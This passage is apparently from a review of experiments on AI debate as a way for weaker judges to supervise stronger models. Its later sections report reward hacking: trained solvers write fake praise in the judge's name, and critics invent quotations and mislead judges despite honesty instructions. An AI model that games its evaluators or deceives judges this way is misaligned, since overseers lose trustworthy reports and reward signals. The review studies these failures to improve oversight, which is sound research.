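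The experiment shows that the theorem's assumptions can fail long before obfuscation becomes an issue. It did not test obfuscation itself, as Guan and Hou acknowledge, because the debates were too shallow for long chains of dependent claims and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator alone first, on coherent subclaims with reliable labels, and only then letting the two models compete.

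### Accurate quotations from a wrong source

A premise can also be false because the source is wrong. If a debater quotes the source accurately, a program that checks quotations will mark the quote as verified. An opponent who has only the same source has no way to see the error.

*When to Trust Context* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested debates about such sources with 600 factual questions, each accompanied by a passage. Half of the passages were correct. In the other half, the researchers changed only the fact that answers the question. One question asks in what year a census counted 35 people in the Iranian village of Lukhi. The correct answer is 2006, but one altered passage gives 1966 and another 2106.

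One debater defends the answer in the passage, and the other defends the answer that the model gives from memory. The judge is a copy of the same model and picks one of the answers after one, three or five rounds. This judge can read the passage, so it isn't context-blind, but reading a passage doesn't reveal that a year in it is wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Correct passage, 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | Altered passage, 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
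|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7 | 83.3 | 90.3 | 24.0 | 14.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 57.3 | 45.7 | 45.3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 55.7 | 94.7 | 97.0 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 61.7 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 50.3 | 30.0 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.7 | 92.3 | 93.3 | 35.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 |

Longer debates made every judge more accurate when the passage was correct and less accurate when it wasn't. The judges started out favouring memory and moved towards the passage in both cases, so they weren't getting better at telling good passages from bad ones. They may have moved because the passage's defender could keep pointing to a text while the opponent had only a recollection.

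Small alterations lowered accuracy the most. With the subtlest alterations, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 46.7% (28 of 60 questions) after one round to 3.3% (two of 60) after five. With the most blatant, it fell only from 56.7% to 46.7%. A census dated 2106 is obviously wrong whatever the debaters say, but when the false year is plausible, the opponent has nothing to cite to show that it is wrong.

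The low scores on altered passages are partly unavoidable, because a judge that spotted every alteration would still need to recall the right answer from memory. Zhou and colleagues calculate that Sonnet would have scored 47.7% if it had spotted them all. Five rounds of debate made Sonnet considerably worse than the 43.0% it scored without debate, when it read only the passage and a few worked examples. The other four models did somewhat better on altered passages after five rounds than with no debate.

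Whether a longer debate is worthwhile depends on how many sources are wrong. For Sonnet, five rounds beat one unless more than about 59% of the passages are altered, and a collection with that many errors would be unusual. The last two rounds are harder to justify, because going from three rounds to five gained two correct answers on the 300 unaltered passages and lost 16 on the 300 altered ones.

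Zhou and colleagues' method, SR-DCR, hides the passage from the debater who argues from memory. The judge reads the debate and rules only on whether the passage is reasonable. If it is, the system gives the passage's answer. If not, the system gives the model's remembered answer when the model is at least 90% confident in it, and otherwise abstains. With Haiku, SR-DCR raised accuracy on altered passages to 49.9% while keeping it at 95.3% on correct ones. The published percentages imply that the researchers left some altered-passage questions out of the count, presumably those on which the system abstained, so the comparison with ordinary debate is too favourable to SR-DCR.

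The method depends on the model having already learned the fact, so it fails for an unfamiliar story or a company's private records. In a test without debate, Zhou and colleagues gave models an altered passage on a subject the models had little or no knowledge of. The models adopted the false value more than 70% of the time, even when the alteration was blatant. A debate opponent with the same lack of knowledge would need a second document to contradict the passage.

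## When nothing is hidden from the judge

Experiments have mostly found that debate helps judges less when they can see all the evidence, even though they can then check the debaters' premises. Such judges tend to be more accurate, but reading a debate often adds little to what they could have worked out alone.

### The same protocols with and without a hidden text

Kenton and colleagues compared the two situations on 128 questions from each of nine sets. For three sets, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see: a short story, a Wikipedia article, or an expert's explanation of the answer to a hard science question. For the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of these were text only and covered mathematics, logic, common misconceptions, and general and scientific knowledge. The sixth included images. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debaters and consultants,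 and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models.

When there was a hidden text, every judge except the weakest did better after a debate than after a consultancy or with no help. But all four judges did best when they could read the text.

On the five text-only sets with nothing hidden, debate still beat consultancy, but judges rarely did better with a debate than on their own. Only GPT-3.5 clearly gained from reading one (*p* = .037). Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini Pro 1.5, both did worse with a debate than without one. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to learn from the arguments, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had nothing to learn from copies of itself. They also suspect that training prepares models better for answering questions than for judging debates.

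Missing evidence does not explain most of the mistakes. The researchers read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winning argument. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. Six of these involved an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater interpreted in its own favour, and only one required facts that the judge could not have checked.

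Kenton and colleagues also made the comparison with consultancy more realistic by looking separately at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have given anyway. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. In the cases Kenton and colleagues separated out, the consultant was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the text-only questions without one, and 71% of the questions with images.

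Judges found these consultants equally convincing whether the consultants had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. On questions with a hidden text, the loss outweighed the gain, so judges were more accurate with the consultant alone.

An opponent helps a judge most when the model being supervised is often wrong. A judge who always believes a model that is right 88% of the time will also be right 88% of the time. If an opponent makes the judge reject a tenth of the right answers, the judge's accuracy drops by 8.8 points, and the judge has to catch 73% of the wrong answers to break even. If the model is right only 71% of the time, catching about a quarter of the wrong answers is enough.

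### A critic who knows better than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge who can see everything. A model called the proposer solves a problem, and a copy called the critic decides whether the solution is right. The critic may agree, so neither side has to defend something it thinks is false. Both then make two rounds of speeches. The judge, a weaker model from the same developer, reads the problem, the solution and the speeches, and rules on whether the solution is correct.

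The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. For comparison, the judge also ruled after seeing only the solution, and after a consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, calculated from the published error rates. The last column shows how often the critic's own decision was correct.

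| Debaters and judge | Problems | Judge, solution only | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 75.8 | 80.8 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 63.0 | 69.7 | 80.7 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 78.3 | 80.5 | 87.9 | 89.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 83.3 | 81.9 | 83.1 | 79.8 |
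| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 74.9 | 76.4 | 77.6 | 76.4 |

Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 11 points in the top three rows and by about one point in the other two. Elasky and colleagues mainly use a different measure, macro-F1, because a judge who approves everything can have a high accuracy if most solutions are correct. Suppose a judge accepts *a* correct solutions and *b* wrong ones, and rejects *c* correct ones. Its F1 score for correct solutions is

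F1 = 2*a* ÷ (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

The F1 score for wrong solutions counts rejections in the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70 solutions out of 100 are correct and the judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 score is 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. On this measure, debate's advantage over consultancy was 14 to 16 points in the top three rows. In the other two rows, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

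The critic's accuracy explains the pattern. In the top three rows, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than a judge who saw only the solution. In the fourth row it was less accurate than that judge, and in the fifth it was only 1.5 points more accurate. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does alone. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so this advantage is not enough by itself.

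One of the programming tasks shows what a good critic contributes. The program has to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given sum. The proposer's program rejected only sums below *n*. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, and approved the program. The critic pointed out that the sum can never be below 2*n* − 1, because the root's subtree contains all *n* nodes and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees contains at least one. The judge worked this out for itself, then tried a new case with three nodes and a required sum of 3. The program built a tree whose sum was 5, so the judge rejected the program. The critic's point, like a checked quotation in a debate about a hidden story, gave the judge something small enough to test.

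Debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks as the judge's ability approaches the debaters'. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger model that played the debaters, debate's lead fell from 14.0 points of macro-F1 to 3.3. The judge's score after a debate hardly changed, but its score after a consultancy rose. Removing the judge's instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own tests also halved debate's lead with the smaller judge, to 7.3 points, again because the judge scored higher after a consultancy. With both changes, the lead was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

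In the top three rows of the table, the judge's accuracy after a debate was within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have done almost as well by accepting the critic's decision without a judge. This would be safe here because the critic chose its own side and had no incentive to mislead anyone. Debate is meant for supervising models that might mislead, and the experiment included no such critic. It also covered only five pairings, so the condition is more a hypothesis than an established rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

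### Criticism taken as testimony

Elasky and colleagues add a second requirement, that the judge check what the critic says. To measure this, they had a Claude Opus model read the judges' verdicts and note whether each judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the code or working out the puzzle's rule again. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts that included such a check:

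| Judge | Solution only | Solution and critic's opening | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78 | 100 | 88 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94 | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67 | 16 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61 | 25 | 67 | 53 |

The two judges that gained nothing from debate checked much less once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues describe them as summarising the critic's view as testimony instead of verifying it. In one gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly warned that the program failed when its input was 0. The judge replied with a table of test cases in which a special rule for 0 gave the right answer. The program had no such rule, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

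Both requirements failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether the lack of checking did any harm by itself. The gpt-oss judge had little to gain from a critic less accurate than itself, however carefully it checked. Pairing that judge with a more accurate critic would help separate the two explanations. Nobody compared the reviewing model's labels with a person's, but a fall from 67% to 16% is probably too large to come from labelling errors alone.

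Checking can also go wrong. In one debate, the proposer and the critic agreed that a correct program was correct, but the Qwen3.5-35B judge overruled them because it believed one line would overwrite the end of a list. The line directly above prevented this. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the instruction to construct a counterexample encouraged the judge to invent one.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings that benefited from debate, the judge reached the same verdict with the full debate as with only the critic's opening on 94% to 99% of problems. Using only the critic's opening also cut the cost per puzzle, including the verdict, from $1.55 to about $0.76 with the Claude models and from $0.49 to $0.13 with the Gemini models. The studies of hidden stories also found little or no benefit from extra rounds. These results are all about verdicts, so rebuttals might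 still be useful for training.

An earlier pilot by the same team shows how much such results depend on a reliable answer key. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, judges approved 90% of the programs that the benchmark marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers blame faulty tests. One task asks for a series of dates that includes the first and last days, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters gave ten and the judge agreed, which was counted as the judge's error. The team later found problems in more than half of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. This is a good reason to leave the benchmark out of the main study, but the results therefore omit the benchmark on which debate did worst. Repeating the debates on the repaired tasks would test whether faulty tests explain the result.

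### Judges who already have an opinion

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models, using ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them, and then chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which had no source text and argued from what they had learned in training. The researchers recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is likely to choose the wrong statement about American policy on them in the 1970s.

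The study analysed 507 human judgments across five conditions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate and judged alone (*p* = .028). Among people who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

The published percentages imply that only about 92 people were in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be chance. The debate group also started unusually low. People who guess twice will be right about half the time on the second guess, so some of the group's improvement could have come from repeated guessing. A separate group read a debate and then discussed it with others. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began. That increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (*p* = .118),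 but repeated guessing can't explain it because accuracy started near 50%.

The results for model judges were mixed. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-4o and two Gemini models changed by about three points or less. Most of the larger models already knew the subject well, so they had little room to improve.

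The researchers therefore also instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with false beliefs improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 judges with false beliefs got worse, from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers told judges both to answer from their assigned perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model that stuck to the false belief may have given more weight to its assigned role.

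Rahman and colleagues had earlier studied people with stronger opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about Covid and 34 sceptics to judge whether 121 claims about the disease were true. The GPT-4o debaters and consultants had web pages to cite, but the judges saw only the arguments, so some of the evidence was hidden from them. When a side defended a false version of a claim, the researchers also gave it real misinformation to cite.

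The table gives the percentage of correct judgments before and after each session:

| Judges' views on Covid | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4 → 55.9 | 64.2 → 71.1 |
| Sceptical | 59.3 → 64.3 | 62.0 → 69.0 |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for people with mainstream views because consultants misled them more. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct initial answer, judges with mainstream views kept that answer 39.5% of the time and sceptics 60.9%.

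Judges' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. A judge who always said 50% would get a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). The judges averaged 0.231 after a debate, which is only slightly better, and 0.335 after a consultancy, which is clearly worse.

### Panels that share their evidence

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. When they combined people's answers by majority vote, the group's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% afterwards. When they weighted votes by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are the largest gains in the study, but they partly reflect the low starting points. Individually, these people were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so majority voting added about one point and confidence-weighted voting added about four.

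Group discussion did not further improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. In another condition, people discussed the question with two models, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, though this increase could be due to chance.

Discussion sometimes lowered accuracy when all the judges were copies of one model. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, some instructed to hold a true belief and the others a false one. Requiring the panels to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Accuracy fell even when two of the three judges held the true belief, from 92.6% to 81.9%.

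The judges mostly gave in to the majority, whether or not it was right. In panels that did not have to agree, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25.1% of the time, and judges in the majority 8.2%. A lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often (25.8%) than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it (17.7%). In panels that mixed several models, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. The members of those panels also had different demographic profiles, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or profiles helped. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

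Copies of a model gain little from discussion partly because they have nothing new to tell each other. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) studied panels that decide whether a given text supports a claim. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat play a sceptic, an advocate who looks for support, and an expert in the subject. They all read the same text, give a first verdict, read each other's arguments and then vote. Across 1,950 examples from six benchmarks, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above a single model's to 4.4 points below it.

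We can learn little from that range about the value of discussion, because the single model was the smaller GPT-5 mini. On the benchmark with the 8.5-point gain, the panel was 1.3 points worse than a different single model built for reasoning. The panel's arguments and errors are more useful evidence. Ji compared the arguments' meanings with a program and found that second-round arguments were usually very close to ones already made. The advocate and the expert also made many of the same mistakes, with a correlation between their errors of 0.67 to 0.93 across the benchmarks (1 would mean they were always wrong on the same examples). Two votes decided a case, so the sceptic could not overrule them when they agreed.

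Rewriting the panelists' instructions did not remove the shared errors. On a separate test of 120 examples, the panel got 49 wrong with the original instructions and all seven alternatives. The best alternative corrected seven examples, all of which the panel had previously declined to decide. Ji concludes that discussion mainly changes how readily a panel calls a claim supported, and suggests using different models or giving the panelists different evidence.

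### An inflated benefit or a realistic gap

There is a good case that hiding evidence exaggerates what debate can do. The experimenter takes away the story, which lowers the judge's accuracy, and then credits debate with restoring part of it. When judges could see everything, Kenton and colleagues found little or no gain from debate over letting the judge answer alone. Someone who can read the story should usually do that instead of relying on a debate about it. The hidden-story debates also relied on a program to check quotations, and Kenton and colleagues warn that such a tool may be unrealistic for the questions where people will need help supervising advanced AI.

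The opposing argument is that debate is meant for people who know less than the debaters, so an experiment has to include that gap. Rahman and colleagues defend hiding the sources from their judges by arguing that people often have to evaluate AI arguments without seeing the primary sources. The programming and puzzle results also support this view, because even though the judge could see everything, debate helped only when the critic could do something the judge couldn't. Carro and colleagues similarly explain their own results by proposing that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. On this view, Gemini Pro 1.5's failure to benefit from debates between copies of itself is very little evidence about supervising a stronger system.

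The second argument justifies having a gap, but it doesn't answer the objection that hiding a story from the judge creates a gap in information, not ability. A judge who lacks a skill needs the debater to find a step the judge can follow. The judge of the tree-building program could test a case with three nodes, but the judge of the logic puzzles often ruled the wrong way even after the flaw was pointed out. Gains from hidden stories are therefore a reasonable guide for an editor who has no time to read an archive, but probably too optimistic for a judge who lacks the skill to follow the argument.

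The hard science questions used by Kenton and colleagues come close to separating the two effects, because they appear both with an expert's explanation that only the debaters can read and with no explanation. But the explanation also makes the debaters better informed, so the two versions differ in more than what the judge can see. A cleaner experiment would give the same debate transcripts to two groups of judges, let only one group read the text as well, and have other groups answer without any debate. Varying the time allowed would then show how long a text has to be, or how rushed its reader, before a debate is more useful than the text.

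## What happens when models are trained on the judge's verdicts

Debaters trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to invent facts that win. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score without getting better at the task. Most of the debaters described so far were not trained this way, and the results were mixed for those that were. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on stories hidden from the judge, which made the judge slightly more accurate. The models that Guan and Hou trained in prover-estimator debate learned little.

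### A solver, a critic and a rebuttal

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran a larger test on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model provides the reward instead of a person. They trained a Gemini model to solve problems and used a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw the whole problem, so it was limited by its ability rather than by missing information. It could solve about 67% of the problems. The solver started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge, which stayed the same throughout training.

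There were three setups:

- **Solver alone.** The solver writes a solution, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- **Solver and critic.** A copy of the solver criticises the solution before the judge decides.
- **Solver, critic and rebuttal.** The solver also replies to the critic.

The judge votes eight times on each solution. The solver's reward *r* is the share of votes that accept its answer, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. One model learns both roles, and neither the judge nor the other player sees its reasoning. Critiques and rebuttals have a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and longer ones lose some reward. For comparison, the researchers also trained a solver on the correct answers, which was likely to work at least as well as training on any judge's verdicts.

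The judge rules only on the final answer, so a critic that exposes a flaw in the reasoning hasn't shown that the answer is wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes part of debate's theoretical advantage, which is that the judge has to check only one disputed step.

### An unproved theorem counts as an error

The judge's instructions let a solution use standard definitions and well-known facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree without proving them. If the solution relies on a more advanced result, such as a theorem from a paper or a blog post, without proving it in full, the judge must rule the solution incorrect. The judge decides what counts as advanced. The instructions also warn that the solver might cite results that don't exist.

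Under this rule, an invented theorem fails even if no critic challenges it, which is the opposite of accepting every uncontested premise. A similar rule would have stopped the judge in the free-will debates from rewarding the citation of "Doe et al. (2024)".

The rule also rejects some correct answers. A solution that cites a real theorem and reaches the correct answer should win under the judge's main instruction, but it loses under this rule. The rule does nothing about false statements that the solver presents as its own reasoning. Its effect is unknown, because the researchers report no training run without it. It can't explain any difference between the setups, since the judge had the same rule in all of them.

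### How to score the judge

Like Elasky and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues use a measure that doesn't reward a judge for accepting everything. Theirs is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) ÷ √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* is the number of correct answers the judge accepts and *FN* the number it rejects. *FP* is the number of wrong answers it accepts and *TN* the number it rejects. The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every verdict is wrong.

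Suppose a solver gets 70 problems out of 100 right, both before and after training. In this invented example, it has learned only to be more persuasive:

| | *TP* | *FN* | *FP* | *TN* | Answers accepted | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 75 | 85% | 0.63 |
| After training | 68 | 2 | 25 | 5 | 93 | 73% | 0.25 |

An accuracy of 73% is only three points higher than accepting every answer would give. The MCC shows more clearly that the verdicts have lost most of their value. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training.

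### Accuracy and judge quality over training

The researchers also repeated the experiment with a weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. This table shows how the judge's MCC and the solver's accuracy on new problems changed:

| Judge | Setup | Judge's MCC | Solver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Solver alone | Fell steadily | Peaked at 72.6%, then fell |
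| Standard | Solver and critic | Stable for much longer | Peaked at 74.7% and stayed high |
| Standard | With rebuttal | No advantage over critic alone | No advantage over critic alone |
| Weakened | Solver alone | Least stable | Worst of the three |
| Weakened | Solver and critic | In between | In between |
| Weakened | With rebuttal | Most stable | Nearly matched the standard judge with a critic |

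The solver peaked at 77.3% when trained on the correct answers, 72.6% when trained on a judge's verdicts without the critic, and 74.7% when the critic was added. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of what the solver lost by learning from a judge.

The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than what happened after the peak. With the solver alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Developers who don't know the correct answers would see only the rising reward, so they wouldn't know when to stop. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training, so stopping late did little harm.

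Some of this stability may have come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver's first answer. So after the same number of steps, the solver in a debate had less practice at persuading the judge. The researchers don't report a solver-alone run at the lower rate, which would show how much this mattered. But slower learning can't easily explain the higher peak or why a rebuttal helped with the weakened judge.

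### What the solver learned to write

The solver that was trained alone learned to write as if it were the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions did this when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The solver also used authoritative language, took shortcuts and declared that problems were flawed. With the weakened judge, it wrote statements such as "The judge is convinced". The standard judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial.

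In one published example, a boss leaves nine letters for a secretary during the day, putting each new one on top of the pile. The secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunchtime we know only that the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters in the afternoon?

The solver correctly observed that any of letters 1 to 7 might remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible piles. It then assumed that letter 9 always arrives next and that the secretary types it first, so it answered 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 has *k* + 1 possible places in the order, and there is one more order without it. The correct total is

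Σ C(7, *k*) × (*k* + 2) = 448 + 256 = 704

where C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* letters from seven. After its answer, the solver added approving comments in the names of the critic and the judge, including "Bob can't find flaws". The real judge repeated the solver's steps and accepted 128. There was no citation in the argument, so the citation rule didn't apply, and nobody was there to point out that letter 9 might already be gone.

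Tricks like these carry over easily from one problem to another. Rewards on training problems and new problems differed much less when they came from a judge than when they were based on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. For example, a model can add praise written in the judge's name to any solution, but knowing how to count piles of letters helps with few other problems.

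With a critic present, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but late in training it showed none of the other tricks. In one debate, it had to minimise the product of two sums that add up to 8. It derived a lower limit for one of the sums and wrongly assumed that the sum could reach it. The critic replied, in under 100 words, that at this limit an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution. The judge, a weaker model, checked this and rejected the solver's answer of about 15.86. The correct answer was about 15.97.

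Training also overrode instructions to deceive. In separate runs, the researchers told the solver to give convincing wrong answers. It did so at first, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", but later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, apparently because correct answers were an easier way to win. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of a solver with normal instructions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive may not stop as readily as one that is following a prompt.

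### What the critic learned to write

Training also made the critic less likely to follow instructions to be honest. In most runs, the researchers told it to confirm correct solutions and never to mislead the judge. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but it received no reward when the judge accepted a solution, and by late training it rarely conceded. It learned to point out skipped steps and to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When arguing to the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. A program could catch invented quotations from the solution or the question, as in the hidden-story debates, but these debates didn't use one.

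In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they tolerate a lying critic because developers use only the solver's first answer after training, as in the original proposal. The critic's job is to make the strongest possible case against that answer, whether or not it is correct. This is a more modest aim than the original hope that both debaters would tell the truth, and it works only while the judge can tell real flaws from false ones. In early runs without word limits, the critic won almost every debate with long critiques, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training teaches players to hack the judge by default, unless designers restrict them. But a 100-word limit may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error.

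A critic can also identify the right answer and fail to convince the judge of it. In another test, the researchers used the correct answers to train only the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change.

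A smaller experiment in 2026 used easier mathematics problems, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters as solver and critic, and a Llama model with 8 billion as judge. In the longer version, the critic spoke twice, including last. It learned to call the solution correct in its first speech and then condemn it harshly in its second, without pointing to a real flaw. The judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

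Even so, the solver kept improving, and finished above a solver trained with the judge alone. This can happen because training compares a model's attempts with one another. The average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is

share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

A judge that accepts 12% of correct answers and 4% of wrong ones makes many mistakes, but correct answers still receive three times as much reward on average. The result comes from a single run on problems the starting model already solved fairly well, so it is weak evidence that training generally works despite a hacked judge.

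Accepting a wrong answer is more dangerous than rejecting a right one. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the programming and puzzle debates, points out that rewarding a bad answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. A solver can also look for errors that the judge accepts and repeat them, whereas it gains nothing when the judge rejects a right answer.

### Does the critic need training?

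In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training, without changing any model's weights, by selecting the solutions that a weaker judge rated highest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. On programming problems, selecting with the judge alone raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and grid puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

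Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference in Arcadia Alignment's experiment, so an ordinary critic seemed to be enough. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite because, in their early runs, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. Both findings could be right, since a solver that trains for many steps has time to learn what a fixed critic overlooks, while one that only picks the best of 20 samples does not. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that its selection may have been too mild to show the benefit of a stronger critic.

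An example from Arcadia Alignment shows how a verdict can reward a false premise. The solver's program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree with equal arms. For two arms of length one, its formula gave 6. The critic wrote that the right number was 4, and the judge gave the solver no chance of winning. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the right number is 5, because the first step reaches one tip and getting from there to the other tip takes four steps on average. Training on the verdict would have reinforced the critic's false value along with its correct conclusion that the formula fails.

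### A judge that answers before it reads

The opposite of a context-blind design lets the judge see the evidence but hides the argument until the judge has worked out its own answer. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* with models that train on their own verdicts and have no critic.

Zhou had a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters write several answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems (GSM8K), then judge them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou then trained the model to favour the answers it had accepted. The model was made to answer with little reasoning, so that there would be many wrong answers it could mistakenly accept. After two rounds of training, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but still only about 20% were correct. This inflation disappeared when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, so training on the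 judge's verdicts had caused it.

Other judges accepted the same errors. Even when judges from three model families all had to agree, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The original judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to solve each problem itself and reject when uncertain. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the solver's, which remained visible, and to accept only a match. With this change, the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. Hiding the solver's answer completely gave almost the same result.

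The stricter test may explain some of that drop, since the judge had previously accepted any answer it scored at 0.5 or more. But a judge that had copied the solver's answer would have passed the stricter test too, so the low figure shows that writing an answer first made the judge work independently, which the instruction alone had not done.

Zhou trained a solver with rewards from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the solver's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This method prevented reward hacking, but it taught the solver no mathematics, and the solver's accuracy stayed roughly the same.

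### Why the judge must be able to solve the problem

Suppose the judge solves a share *s* of problems correctly and works independently of the solver. It accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so

share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − *s*

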